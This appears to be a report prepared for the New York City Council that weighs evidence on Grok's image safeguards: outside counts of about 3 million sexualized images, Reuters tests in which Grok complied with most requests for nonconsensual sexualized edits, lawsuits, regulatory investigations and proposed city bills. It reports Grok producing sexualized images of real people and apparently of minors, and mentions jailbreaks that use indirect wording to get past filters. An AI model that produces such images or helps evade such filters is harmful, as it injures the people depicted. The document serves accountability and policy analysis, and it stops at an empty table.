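Kim can testify about staffing, policies and managers' attitudes until September 2025. He left four months before the January restrictions, so he has no first-hand knowledge of the safeguards that Menin tested. Asato can show that Grok caused her harm and that the company removed some images but kept others. Her experience does not establish how often this happens to other people. Users targeted her after she criticized Musk and Grok in public, which made her much more likely than most women to be a victim.

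| Claim | Records that could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Three of 200 technical employees worked on safety training | Staff lists and team assignments from several dates in 2024 and 2025 |
| Kim warned about weapons | His messages to Ba and Hendrycks, and his July 2025 proposal for tests |
| Ba dismissed safety work | Messages, meeting notes and statements from others who were present |
| The company accepted "tasteful nudes" | Its content rules and its instructions to the workers who rated Grok's output |
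| Ba fired Kim because of his warnings | Performance reviews, plans for the presentation and Ba's messages before September 15 |
| Grok added sexual details that no user requested | The original request, any rewritten version and the finished video |
| The company removed images that broke its terms | Asato's reports, the dates of removal and a list of what it left up |

SpaceXAI presumably holds most of these records. Kim might have some of his own messages, but companies usually require departing employees to return their files, and a confidentiality agreement could limit what he may share. The instructions to the workers who rated Grok's output would be especially useful to the Council because they could show whether the company distinguished real people from imaginary ones when it decided which nudes were acceptable. Comparing the versions from before and after January 2026 would show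 whether the company's standards changed.

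## Counts and tests by outside researchers and reporters

In January 2026, three groups outside xAI studied how many of the images Grok was posting on X were sexualized. The highest estimate was about 3 million in 11 days. Reuters then asked Grok for sexualized images of people who had not consented, and Grok complied with most of the requests, although X had just announced new restrictions. These are still the best figures on how often Grok makes such images, and they were at least eight months old when SpaceXAI testified.

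Counts of public posts and tests with set requests measure different things. If users make R requests and a share f of them gets past the safeguards, Grok produces R × f images. A count of public posts estimates that product, but only for images that appear in public. The count can fall by 90% because the filters improved or because 90% of the users lost interest. A test estimates f directly, but only for the requests that the testers chose.

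### Three counts from January

The estimate of 3 million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The center, a nonprofit that studies online hate, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. It sorted the sample with an AI tool, which Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The center counted a realistic image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. By that definition, 12,995 of the 20,000 were sexualized, and 101 of those appeared to show children.

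The New York Times published a separate estimate the same day in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The reporters wrote that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. Two AI models analyzed 525,000 of these, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. The reporters estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

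The earliest of the three is *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for 8,500 users and used a Google model to classify whether each one showed a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar results, though a sample that small has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

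| Study | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 (images analyzed: January 1 to 7) | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |

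The three results are closer than they look. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same was true of the center's sample, about 53% of all its images were sexualized pictures of women, which would account for half of the gap between the center's 65% and the Times's 41%. The rest probably comes from differences in definition. The center counted all swimwear, while the Times reporters called their estimate conservative.

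The 65% figure is the sexualized share of the images Grok posted. The researchers did not see the requests Grok refused, so none of these percentages measures how often prohibited requests succeeded.

The center also did not study the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether the person in a picture had consented, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether there was an original at all. The total of 3 million would include an invented woman in a swimsuit, or a user's own beach photograph with a new background, so some later coverage goes too far in calling all the images deepfakes.

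But Bouchaud's data suggest that consent was often missing. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. Only some of the 50,000 posts, about a quarter or more, asked for images, so the 97.5% figure does not apply exactly to image requests. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images Bouchaud examined, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

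Senator Gillibrand's office cited a figure of about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute, far below the center's total, which works out to 190 a minute. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported a matching estimate for December 31 by the AI detection company Copyleaks. The Copyleaks and center figures do not contradict each other, because Copyleaks counted only images it judged nonconsensual, in the stream of posts it was observing, on a day when the surge had barely begun.

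X and xAI did not respond to the Times. SpaceDaily reported that xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", when the news agency AFP asked about the center's count.

### From 20,000 images to 3 million

The center's main estimate is the sexualized share of the sample multiplied by the total number of images. Its published results imply an unrounded total of about 4.62 million:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 0.64975

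0.64975 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.00 million

Another random sample would have produced a slightly different share. For a share p in a sample of n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.64975 × 0.35025 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

The share is therefore 65%, give or take about 0.7 percentage points, which is between 2.97 million and 3.03 million of the 4.62 million images. This range assumes that the sample was random and that the total is right. The total seems sound, since the Times reporters obtained a similar one, 4.4 million for a period two days shorter, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

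The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. The same calculation gives a share of 0.505% and a total of about 23,300, with a margin of about 4,500 either way. That margin is 19% of the estimate, compared with 1% for sexualized images overall. For a rare category, the relative margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases found, so halving it would take a sample of about 80,000 images.

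### When the classifier is wrong

Sampling error is probably the smaller problem. An AI tool that sorts images makes two kinds of mistake: it flags some images that do not fit the definition and misses some that do. Precision is the share of flagged images that really fit, and recall is the share of fitting images that the tool flags. The center reported an F1 score of 95% for its tool. The F1 score combines the two:

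F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are equal, false alarms and misses cancel out and the total is about right. But quite different combinations of the two can produce the same score. The true number is the flagged number multiplied by precision and divided by recall, so the estimate of 3 million could shift as follows.

| Precision | Recall | F1 score | Corrected estimate |
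|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 3.00 million |
| 90.5% | 100% | 95% | 2.72 million |
| 100% | 90.5% | 95% | 3.32 million |

The last two rows are extremes, and the truth is probably closer to the first. Still, they move the estimate by about 300,000 images, ten times the sampling margin. A larger sample would not help, because the tool would keep making the same mistakes. The Times analysis, for example, covered 525,000 images, so its sampling error would be close to zero, but its result still depends on which images its second model classified as sexual.

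Even a small error rate can badly distort the count of a rare category. If a tool wrongly flagged one in 200 of the images that did not show a sexualized child, it would add about 100 false positives in a sample of 20,000, doubling the count. The center avoided most of this problem by having people check that everyone counted as a child was clearly under 18. Its figure may still be too low, because the check left out older teenagers who could pass for adults and could not recover images that the tool missed.

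Bouchaud's rate for young people was much lower than the center's. Google's model classified 2% of the images as showing somebody aged 18 or younger, but most of those were not sexualized. Bouchaud examined them by hand and found 30 girls and young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. At that rate, the center's 4.62 million images would include about 7,000 such pictures instead of 23,000. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The center used a broader definition, and its sample came mostly from later days, when the trend had taken off. Both studies found sexualized images that appeared to show children, but the number is more uncertain than the sampling margin suggests.

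### What public posts leave out

All three counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, so they leave out images that Grok's own app and website return privately. Users of the app and website may ask for more extreme material. In early January, researchers at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, saw users of a dark web forum sharing topless images of girls that the users said they had made with Grok (*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026).

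Much of Grok's use seems to be private and sexual. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that adult content accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that may be text or lawful images of imaginary adults, so the figure is weak evidence of how many pictures show real people. But it suggests that researchers who look only at X miss most of what Grok produces.

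Counts also depend heavily on who uses Grok and how often. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and 14 times as many in the next nine. Weaker safeguards presumably do not account for the whole increase. Conger and colleagues link the surge to Musk, who shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. X's one-click editing button was also only days old. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, found that a small group of prolific posters was responsible for a substantial part of the abuse in data from January 7. Suspending those accounts would have reduced the count without making Grok more likely to refuse requests.

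Outsiders also have trouble getting the data. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research into such images by AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the center published its Grok study. The risk of a lawsuit may help explain why nobody seems to have repeated the large January counts.

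### The Reuters test

After X announced new restrictions in January, nine Reuters reporters sent Grok a series of requests to find out when it would make sexualized images without consent (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, five days later.

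The reporters told Grok that the subjects had not consented, which a filter usually cannot determine from a photograph. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, they also said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. Grok made the images despite having the information it needed to refuse. Whether the warnings about vulnerability or humiliation had any effect cannot be determined without knowing how many of the ten unsuccessful requests included them.

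Because there were so few requests, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 70% to 90% for the first round and 53% to 80% for the second. The apparent improvement of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The intervals are probably still too narrow, because only nine people wrote the requests.

The reporters designed their requests to resemble real abuse rather than sampling them at random from what users ask, so the compliance rates of 67% and 82% cannot be generalized to all such requests. But an effective safeguard should not have failed on most of the requests in either round.

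In a smaller test at about the same time, a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. Grok did so for free in its app, on its website and in the chatbot interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account. Like Menin's demonstration, this test involved one person using their own image, so it cannot show how often Grok complies with such requests. It does suggest that testers should include photographs of men, since filters built in response to a scandal about women may work less well for men.

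### Before and after the January restrictions

The share of Grok's public images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to below 10% by January 13–14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's report. Conger and colleagues reported that the total number of images also fell significantly after xAI limited the feature to paying users on January 8. Together, these declines mean that far fewer sexualized images were reaching the public. Reuters also found that the public account was no longer producing "the same flood", in the version of its story that the Irish Examiner published as *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

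It is less clear which safeguard caused the fall. X announced its measure against editing real people into revealing clothing on January 14, after most of the fall had happened. The restriction to paying users is a more likely cause. xAI may also have tightened its filters before announcing anything, and some users may have become bored or worried about being identified.

The January 14 measure seems to have had some effect of its own. Conger and colleagues found that in the following week Grok largely ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis, but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A count of bikinis alone would therefore have shown much more improvement than a count using the center's definition, which covers all swimwear.

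There was little sign of progress outside X. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the X account, including full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19 it was still finding Grok Imagine images of people it suspected were minors. Reuters has no equivalent test from before the restrictions, so its results cannot show whether the chatbot improved, only that it still failed often afterwards.

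About 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in the center's sample (29%) were still accessible on X on January 15, at least a week after Grok posted them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when X removed a post, anyone with the direct address could still open the image.

The company has offered one figure of its own. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the company had told him it had since cut the numbers by 50%, according to *Grok’s sexualized deepfakes violate Canada’s privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026). He replied that many images remained and that he was not satisfied. The cut is surprisingly small compared with the fall that AI Forensics measured. The company's figure might include private images or start from a later, lower baseline, but nobody can compare the two without knowing what the company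 counted and when. By June, xAI was also searching its platforms for sexual deepfakes to remove, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, so fewer images online would not necessarily mean that Grok was making fewer.

### Grok and its rivals

Reuters made the only direct comparison with other companies' tools. Its reporters gave identical requests to tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and all of them refused, Malwarebytes reported. If a rival received all 55 requests from the first round and refused every one, its true failure rate on such requests would probably be below about 5%, against 82% for Grok. The comparison is fair because the requests and the period were the same, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

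Other comparisons are weaker. The Centre for Information Resilience noted that people had abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image tool much less visibly, and took this as a sign that basic safeguards work. The safeguards may work, but abuse of these tools would be less visible anyway, because neither posts its pictures on a social network in reply to strangers. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted by IBTimes UK in June, said that Grok was still below the standard of other mainstream tools, which is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

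The rivals' safeguards can fail too. Two days before SpaceXAI testified, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that security researchers had found a fairly consistent way around the filters on those companies' newer image models. The Reuters comparison still stands, because defeating a filter with a special technique is harder than typing a plain request. But refusing every request in a small test does not prove that a model is safe.

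A more systematic study, *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), followed in November. It tested Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen, but not Grok, on a fixed set of photographs and a fixed set of editing instructions. Both sets included harmless and unsafe examples. Gemini allowed about 13% of the edits with unsafe instructions and GPT about 18%. Neither rate changed much with the safety of the photograph, so the two systems were mostly reacting to the words. GPT refused one unsafe instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, although an automated moderation tool had scored the two as equally risky. The researchers suspect that a single word triggered the refusals.

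Those rates cover several kinds of unsafe content, so they are not comparable with the Reuters results. But the design would work well for testing Grok, because a tester could vary the photograph and the instruction separately to find out whether Grok's filters take any account of the person in the picture.

### What outsiders found closer to the hearing

Most outside work on Grok after February consists of examples. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos made with Grok Imagine, including some of celebrities and of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some were stylized and others looked like photographs, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. Users got around the filters by describing what they wanted indirectly. WIRED's review showed that the problem persisted five months after the January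 restrictions, but it gives no failure rate because nobody knows how many requests Grok refused over that period.

In July, the security company Mindgard found that a simple request that never mentioned sex or violence could lead Grok to make images of nude women or bloody body parts, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). This is evidence that Grok's filters relied too much on the wording of requests. The test appears to have used invented people, so it does not show what Grok would do with a real woman's photograph.

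The finding closest in time to the hearing came in September. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material. Hutchinson gives no sample size or rate. The Times also ran its own experiment, but it tested X's moderation, not Grok's image tools. The experiment covered abuse material that people were sharing on X, some of which the authorities had already flagged.

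None of these later findings includes a failure rate for Grok's editing of real people's photographs. The January and February figures may be out of date, because SpaceXAI released a new model, Image 2.0, in August, and its filters could be better or worse than the ones Reuters tested. If Grok still failed as often as in the second Reuters round, somebody making a similar request in October would have had about a two in three chance of getting the image on the first attempt, and Menin's quick result would be unremarkable. Reuters could measure the current failure rate by sending its 98 requests to the new version.

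## Lawsuits and official investigations

People who sue SpaceXAI can eventually demand records that the outside researchers could not get, such as the requests Grok refused and the warnings managers received. By early December 2026, the American cases had not reached that stage. Most rulings the press reported were about which court should hear a case.

A complaint contains allegations that the filer does not have to prove at that stage. An internal document, a company admission or a court finding would be much better evidence about Grok's safeguards.

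### Ashley St. Clair's case in New York

St. Clair is a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk. She told Fortune (2026) in January that X users were turning pictures from her profile into sexual images. She sued xAI in a New York state court that month, alleging that Grok had created and posted nude pictures of her, including some from when she was a child. Her lawyers argue that Grok is an unsafe product and a public nuisance, which focuses the case more on how xAI designed the tool than on the users who typed the requests.

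xAI moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan, where Judge Andrew L. Carter Jr. took it, according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*. He denied St. Clair's request for an immediate order against the company but told xAI to explain why he should not grant one. He also asked why the case should not go to Texas, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reported. Judges rarely grant such orders before the other side has had a chance to answer, so the denial is not a judgment on Grok.

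xAI's main reported defense has nothing to do with images. The company says that St. Clair accepted terms of service that require users to sue in Texas, and it brought its own suit against her there for breaking them. She called that suit "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the Texas court to throw it out. xAI later asked the court to keep it, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

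This argument has worked for the company in New York. By July, a federal judge there had decided to send a case over nude Grok images to Texas, and the plaintiff had asked the federal appeals court to overrule the decision. On July 8, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported that the judge would not pause the transfer while the petition was pending, because the plaintiff had not shown that it was likely to succeed. The report does not name her, but the court, company and allegations match St. Clair's case. She faced a difficult appeal because the US Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that judges should enforce a valid clause of this kind in all but exceptional cases.

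The same argument has failed elsewhere. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action over Grok deepfakes or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In what appears to be the same case, the plaintiffs said xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens they supposedly saw, KQED reported. One plaintiff had opened an account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. In a separate suit by a plaintiff named Skaggs, a court found the notice of Grok's terms too faint to bind him, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*.

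These clauses could affect many victims, because anybody whose photograph is on X probably has an account there. A woman with no account on X or Grok has not accepted their terms, so xAI would have trouble using them against her. St. Clair's case might be further along if xAI had not spent months disputing where it should be heard. I don't blame the company's lawyers for raising a standard defense, but it doesn't help the public learn why Grok made the pictures.

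### New York's attorney general

In January, New York Attorney General Letitia James and 34 other attorneys general told xAI that its recent changes to Grok were not enough, according to MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026). They asked the company how it would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, remove existing images, act against the users responsible, and let every X user decide whether Grok can edit their content. The D.C. Attorney General's Office published the demands in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

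The fourth demand is the most practical because a user who could switch off editing would not have to rely on a filter to infer whether she consents. But the setting would cover only material on X, and a stranger could still download her photograph and upload it to Grok's own app.

The letter does not legally require a response, but New York's Executive Law lets James, as attorney general, subpoena records and sue over repeated fraud or illegality in business. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico also signed the letter and have since sued. Press coverage of their suits does not mention one by New York. If James is investigating privately, the Council's questions may overlap with hers. She has far more experience than the Council in getting records from companies.

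California acted on its own in January, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. He told the company that helping to create such images violated several state laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. This is a prosecutor's view of the law, and no court has endorsed it. Bonta's office was also investigating Grok, but Barmann had seen no update by late November.

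### Virginia and Oregon

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, and Oregon's, Dan Rayfield, sued on November 23 under their states' consumer protection laws. They worked together on the cases, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's news release (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). To prove the deception claims, the states have to show that the companies misled consumers about safety, not that each picture was illegal or that each person had refused consent. The cases therefore depend heavily on what the companies said and what they knew.

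Jones argues that X made false or misleading statements in January about its measures to stop people from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. He says users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). X might answer that its statement was literally true because it covered only the Grok account on X. Literal truth is a weaker defense here than in a perjury case, because an accurate statement can still mislead consumers by leaving out something important.

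He also says that limiting the feature to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". This is only partly fair, because the change probably contributed to the sharp fall in sexualized images on X that month.

The best documentary evidence in the Virginia suit is Grok's published system prompt. Jones, like Jess Asato's lawyers, cites its instruction to "assume good intent". He says it also stated that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. That is accurate, since a 19-year-old is a teenager, but it is a risky instruction for a tool that can make sexual images. Jones would still need evidence that the prompt governed image requests.

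Rayfield's suit, in Multnomah County Circuit Court, is more specific about what he says the companies left out. He alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filters on requests and generated images, independent evaluations, and monitoring of users' methods of getting around restrictions, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

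In its reply to the suits, issued under the name SpaceXSI, the company gave its clearest public description of its image safeguards, saying that classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after". Castillo Madrid had not given the Council this description five weeks earlier, but presumably could have.

Rayfield and SpaceXAI could both be right if the company added the classifiers, or made them much stricter, after the January outcry. Its statement does not include a date. If the classifiers were already checking everything when Menin ran her test, either they misclassified her picture or it did not qualify as "explicit", the company's word for the images of real people that Grok should refuse to make.

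Rayfield also uses figures on reports to the CyberTipline, the national clearinghouse's system for suspected child exploitation:

- xAI and X together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%.
- xAI has filed more than 135,000 reports since the start of 2025. Fewer than 13,500 of them, or under 10%, initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

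The rise fits the surge in Grok images, but it is weak evidence about Grok's safeguards. X reports material that users upload, whatever its source, and a company that improves its detection will also file more reports. The second figure is more damaging because reports that investigators cannot use do little for children, but it concerns the quality of the reports rather than Grok's image filter.

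Rankin reported that both complaints rely heavily on journalism. Oregon's also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualized images. The Council should therefore not count the lawsuits as separate confirmation of the findings they cite.

### The company's defenses

SpaceXAI mainly blames users. It said the people who made this material deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards, and that it promptly tightened protections once it learned of the misuse. xAI took the same position in July, when it sued a user for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok, as Maruf reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

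That suit may work against xAI. The company alleged that the man had turned non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit images, so by its own account Grok's safeguards failed at least once in the most serious category. Plaintiffs in other cases can generally use such statements as evidence against the company. Blaming the user also doesn't settle whether xAI is liable, since both may have broken the law.

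In the January tests, Reuters reporters got sexualized images with plain requests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that users worked aggressively to defeat the safeguards. The claim may be accurate for some users, especially after the company tightened its filters. Records of the requests would show how many people used special techniques rather than plain requests.

The company could also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, although the parts of its statement that Silverman quotes do not mention it. This 1996 law generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would help X with an image that a user made elsewhere and posted. It is a weaker defense for images that Grok makes, because it does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, and Grok draws the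 body using the user's photograph and request. Section 230 also should not protect a company from liability for its own false statements about its product.

xAI has been more aggressive about new legislation, and sued to block Minnesota's law on "nudify" apps, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

### New Mexico's case against Musk

On December 1, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Musk personally along with five companies, including SpaceX and X. The complaint is 83 pages long, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026). Torrez filed it in the state court in Santa Fe and wants a jury trial.

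Torrez says that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexico adults and children without their consent. Specific victims would make this case stronger than one that relied on national estimates, because the state could ask for the request behind each image. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026), Torrez also describes how a user could reply to a photograph of a woman or child on X with "@Grok put her in a transparent bikini" and get a realistic nude image. It is unclear whether he means that this still worked in December, which would show that X's January measure had failed badly, or that it worked last winter, in which case X says it has since fixed the problem.

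Torrez alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such material, sometimes unprompted, and that management dismissed or ignored them, according to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026). This is the allegation most relevant to the Council, because a company that launches a tool after its own testers have warned about it is in a much worse position than one that misses a flaw.

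Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) pointed out that the state's news release does not date the warnings. A warning from November 2025 would show that managers knew of the danger before they opened image generation to everyone on X, while one from mid-January would show only that they knew after it was in the news. Devin Kim is an obvious possible witness, but the warnings he describes in his own lawsuit are mostly about weapons and bias, so Torrez would need other employees or their messages to prove this allegation.

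Owning or running a company does not usually make someone personally liable for what it does. Torrez would probably have to show that Musk took part in the decisions or knew of the deception and allowed it. Musk might also argue that a New Mexico court has no jurisdiction over him because he lives in Texas. If he loses that argument, New Mexico's lawyers could question him under oath, which the Council had little chance of doing. Courts sometimes excuse top executives from such questioning when other employees know more, but a defendant personally accused of ignoring warnings would find it harder to avoid.

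Torrez is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation of the state's Unfair Practices Act, twice what Jones is seeking in Virginia. He also wants the companies' profits from the alleged conduct. A thousand violations would cost $5 million, which SpaceX could easily afford, so a court order to change Grok would matter more. Much of the suit, including its claims about children's data and the unauthorized practice of law and medicine, has little to do with image safeguards.

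Musk, xAI and SpaceX had not commented in the first reports, according to Faisal. New Mexico recently won a case against Meta under the same law, and a jury found that Meta had willfully broken it. The verdict shows that the state can take a large technology company to trial, but it is not evidence about Grok.

### Investigations abroad

On January 12, 2026, Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, began investigating X over Grok's images. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act two weeks later. Both regulators can demand internal documents. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission can fine it up to 6%. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries in February. French prosecutors searched X's Paris office that month in a criminal investigation that also covers other matters. Rankin's story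 of November 23 mentions foreign investigations but no result from any of them.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, ruled in June that Grok's sexualized deepfakes violated the country's privacy law. This is an official finding, made after he had questioned the company, so it deserves more weight than an attorney general's complaint. But Dufresne was applying Canadian privacy law, and he did not measure how often Grok refuses a request. He also cannot fine the company or order it to change Grok on his own authority, and would have to take it to court.

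### What the cases had established by early December

None of the American suits had produced a reported finding about whether Grok's safeguards work.

| Proceeding | Main allegation | Company documents made public | Admission by the company | Official finding on Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Clair | Grok made nude images of her, some from childhood pictures | None reported | None reported | None; rulings on location and an early request for an order |
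| Virginia and Oregon | The companies left out standard safeguards and misled consumers | System prompt; SpaceX filings on the number of users | In a press statement, that users "found ways to misuse" the image tool | None |
| New Mexico | Musk and his companies ignored warnings | None reported | None; no comment at first | None |
| Canada | Grok's deepfakes violate privacy law | None reported | That images remained after it cut the numbers by half | A violation of privacy law |

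The company's own statements are therefore the strongest evidence from these disputes. It accepts that people got around Grok's safeguards in early 2026. In its defense to Jess Asato's suit in London, it also accepts that some images of her broke its terms. It does not accept that the safeguards were inadequate or that they still fail.

### Getting the records

Discovery in an American civil suit normally lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. The states could use it to get pre-release test results, the dates when the company changed its filters, and messages in which employees raised concerns. St. Clair could ask for the requests and images that involve her. Kim's lawyers have more reason to ask about staffing and his dismissal than about image filters.

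Defendants usually try to have a case dismissed first, so the November and December suits may not yield anything for months. Baltimore sued earlier, in March, and was then the largest city to have done so, according to *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’* (Stempel, 2026). Its case may be the most useful model for New York City, which also has its own lawyers and consumer protection rules.

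The Council would not automatically see what any of these plaintiffs obtain. Judges often let companies mark records as confidential, and the public may see only the records that a lawyer later attaches to a motion or shows to a jury. A case could settle before then, and companies often settle without admitting anything. An attorney general who settles can still insist on outside testing of Grok's image tools and on publishing the results.

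## City bills and existing law

Most of the lawsuits over Grok rely on general consumer and privacy laws. The Council could write a more specific law for New York City, and it was considering two relevant bills when SpaceXAI testified. Intro 504 would let elected officials demand that AI systems stop imitating them, and Intro 2605 would pay people who report AI companies that break the law. Neither bill would directly protect ordinary New Yorkers from the kind of picture Menin made.

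### Intro 504 and AI pictures of officials

Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams introduced Intro 504 on January 29, 2026, three weeks after xAI first restricted Grok's image tools. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026), an elected official or candidate could opt out by notifying the owner of a generative AI system in writing that they do not authorize it to produce manipulated audio, photos or videos with their likeness. The owner would then have to adopt methods that stop users from making such media. An owner that broke the law would be guilty of a misdemeanor and could be fined up to $2,500 per depiction. The official could also ask a court to prohibit the use of their image.

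These duties fall on the company that owns the system, whether or not anybody publishes the picture. The bill seems not to apply to the user who asked for it. It exempts media processed by a third party that the owner does not control. That exception might protect a developer whose model somebody else has downloaded and built into an app, but it would be little help to SpaceX, which owns both Grok and X.

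Williams is mainly worried about deception. She said AI "poses a serious threat to public trust" because it can show officials saying or doing things they never did, BKReader reported. The bill therefore covers much more than sexualized images, and even an innocuous fake photograph of the mayor could count. But it covers very few of Grok's known victims. Ashley St. Clair holds no public office, and Bouchaud found public figures of any kind in only 6% of the images he examined.

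The written notice makes the bill easier to obey, because an official could attach a photograph to it and the company could check requests and finished pictures against a fairly short list of faces.

The penalties are less well designed. If users made 10,000 requests for pictures of officials on the list and the company's filter stopped 99% of them, the 100 pictures that got through could bring up to $250,000 in penalties. A company facing that risk might block every picture that looks like a politician.

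A similar state bill avoids this problem. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as A235, would require only "a reasonable method" of preventing realistic depictions, within 60 days of a notice. A company without one would owe the official $100 per depiction, up to $100,000 in total, so it would owe $10,000 for the same 100 pictures. But A235 counts a method as reasonable only if it is cost-effective and "not overly burdensome", which gives companies an excuse to do little. The bill was in an Assembly committee in January, according to LegiList's *A 235* (2024).

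### Intro 2605 and a whistleblower's share of $1 million

Menin's Intro 2605 would give whistleblowers part of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that violate the law, according to BKReader. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* described the program as a pilot and the first of its kind in the country. Menin said in a statement that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard," as quoted in Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026).

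Public accounts of the bill do not give the percentage of a collected penalty that would go to the whistleblower. The table uses rates from other reward programs to show what the award might be if the city collected $1 million.

| Share | Whistleblower receives | City keeps | Where this rate is used |
|---|---|---|---|
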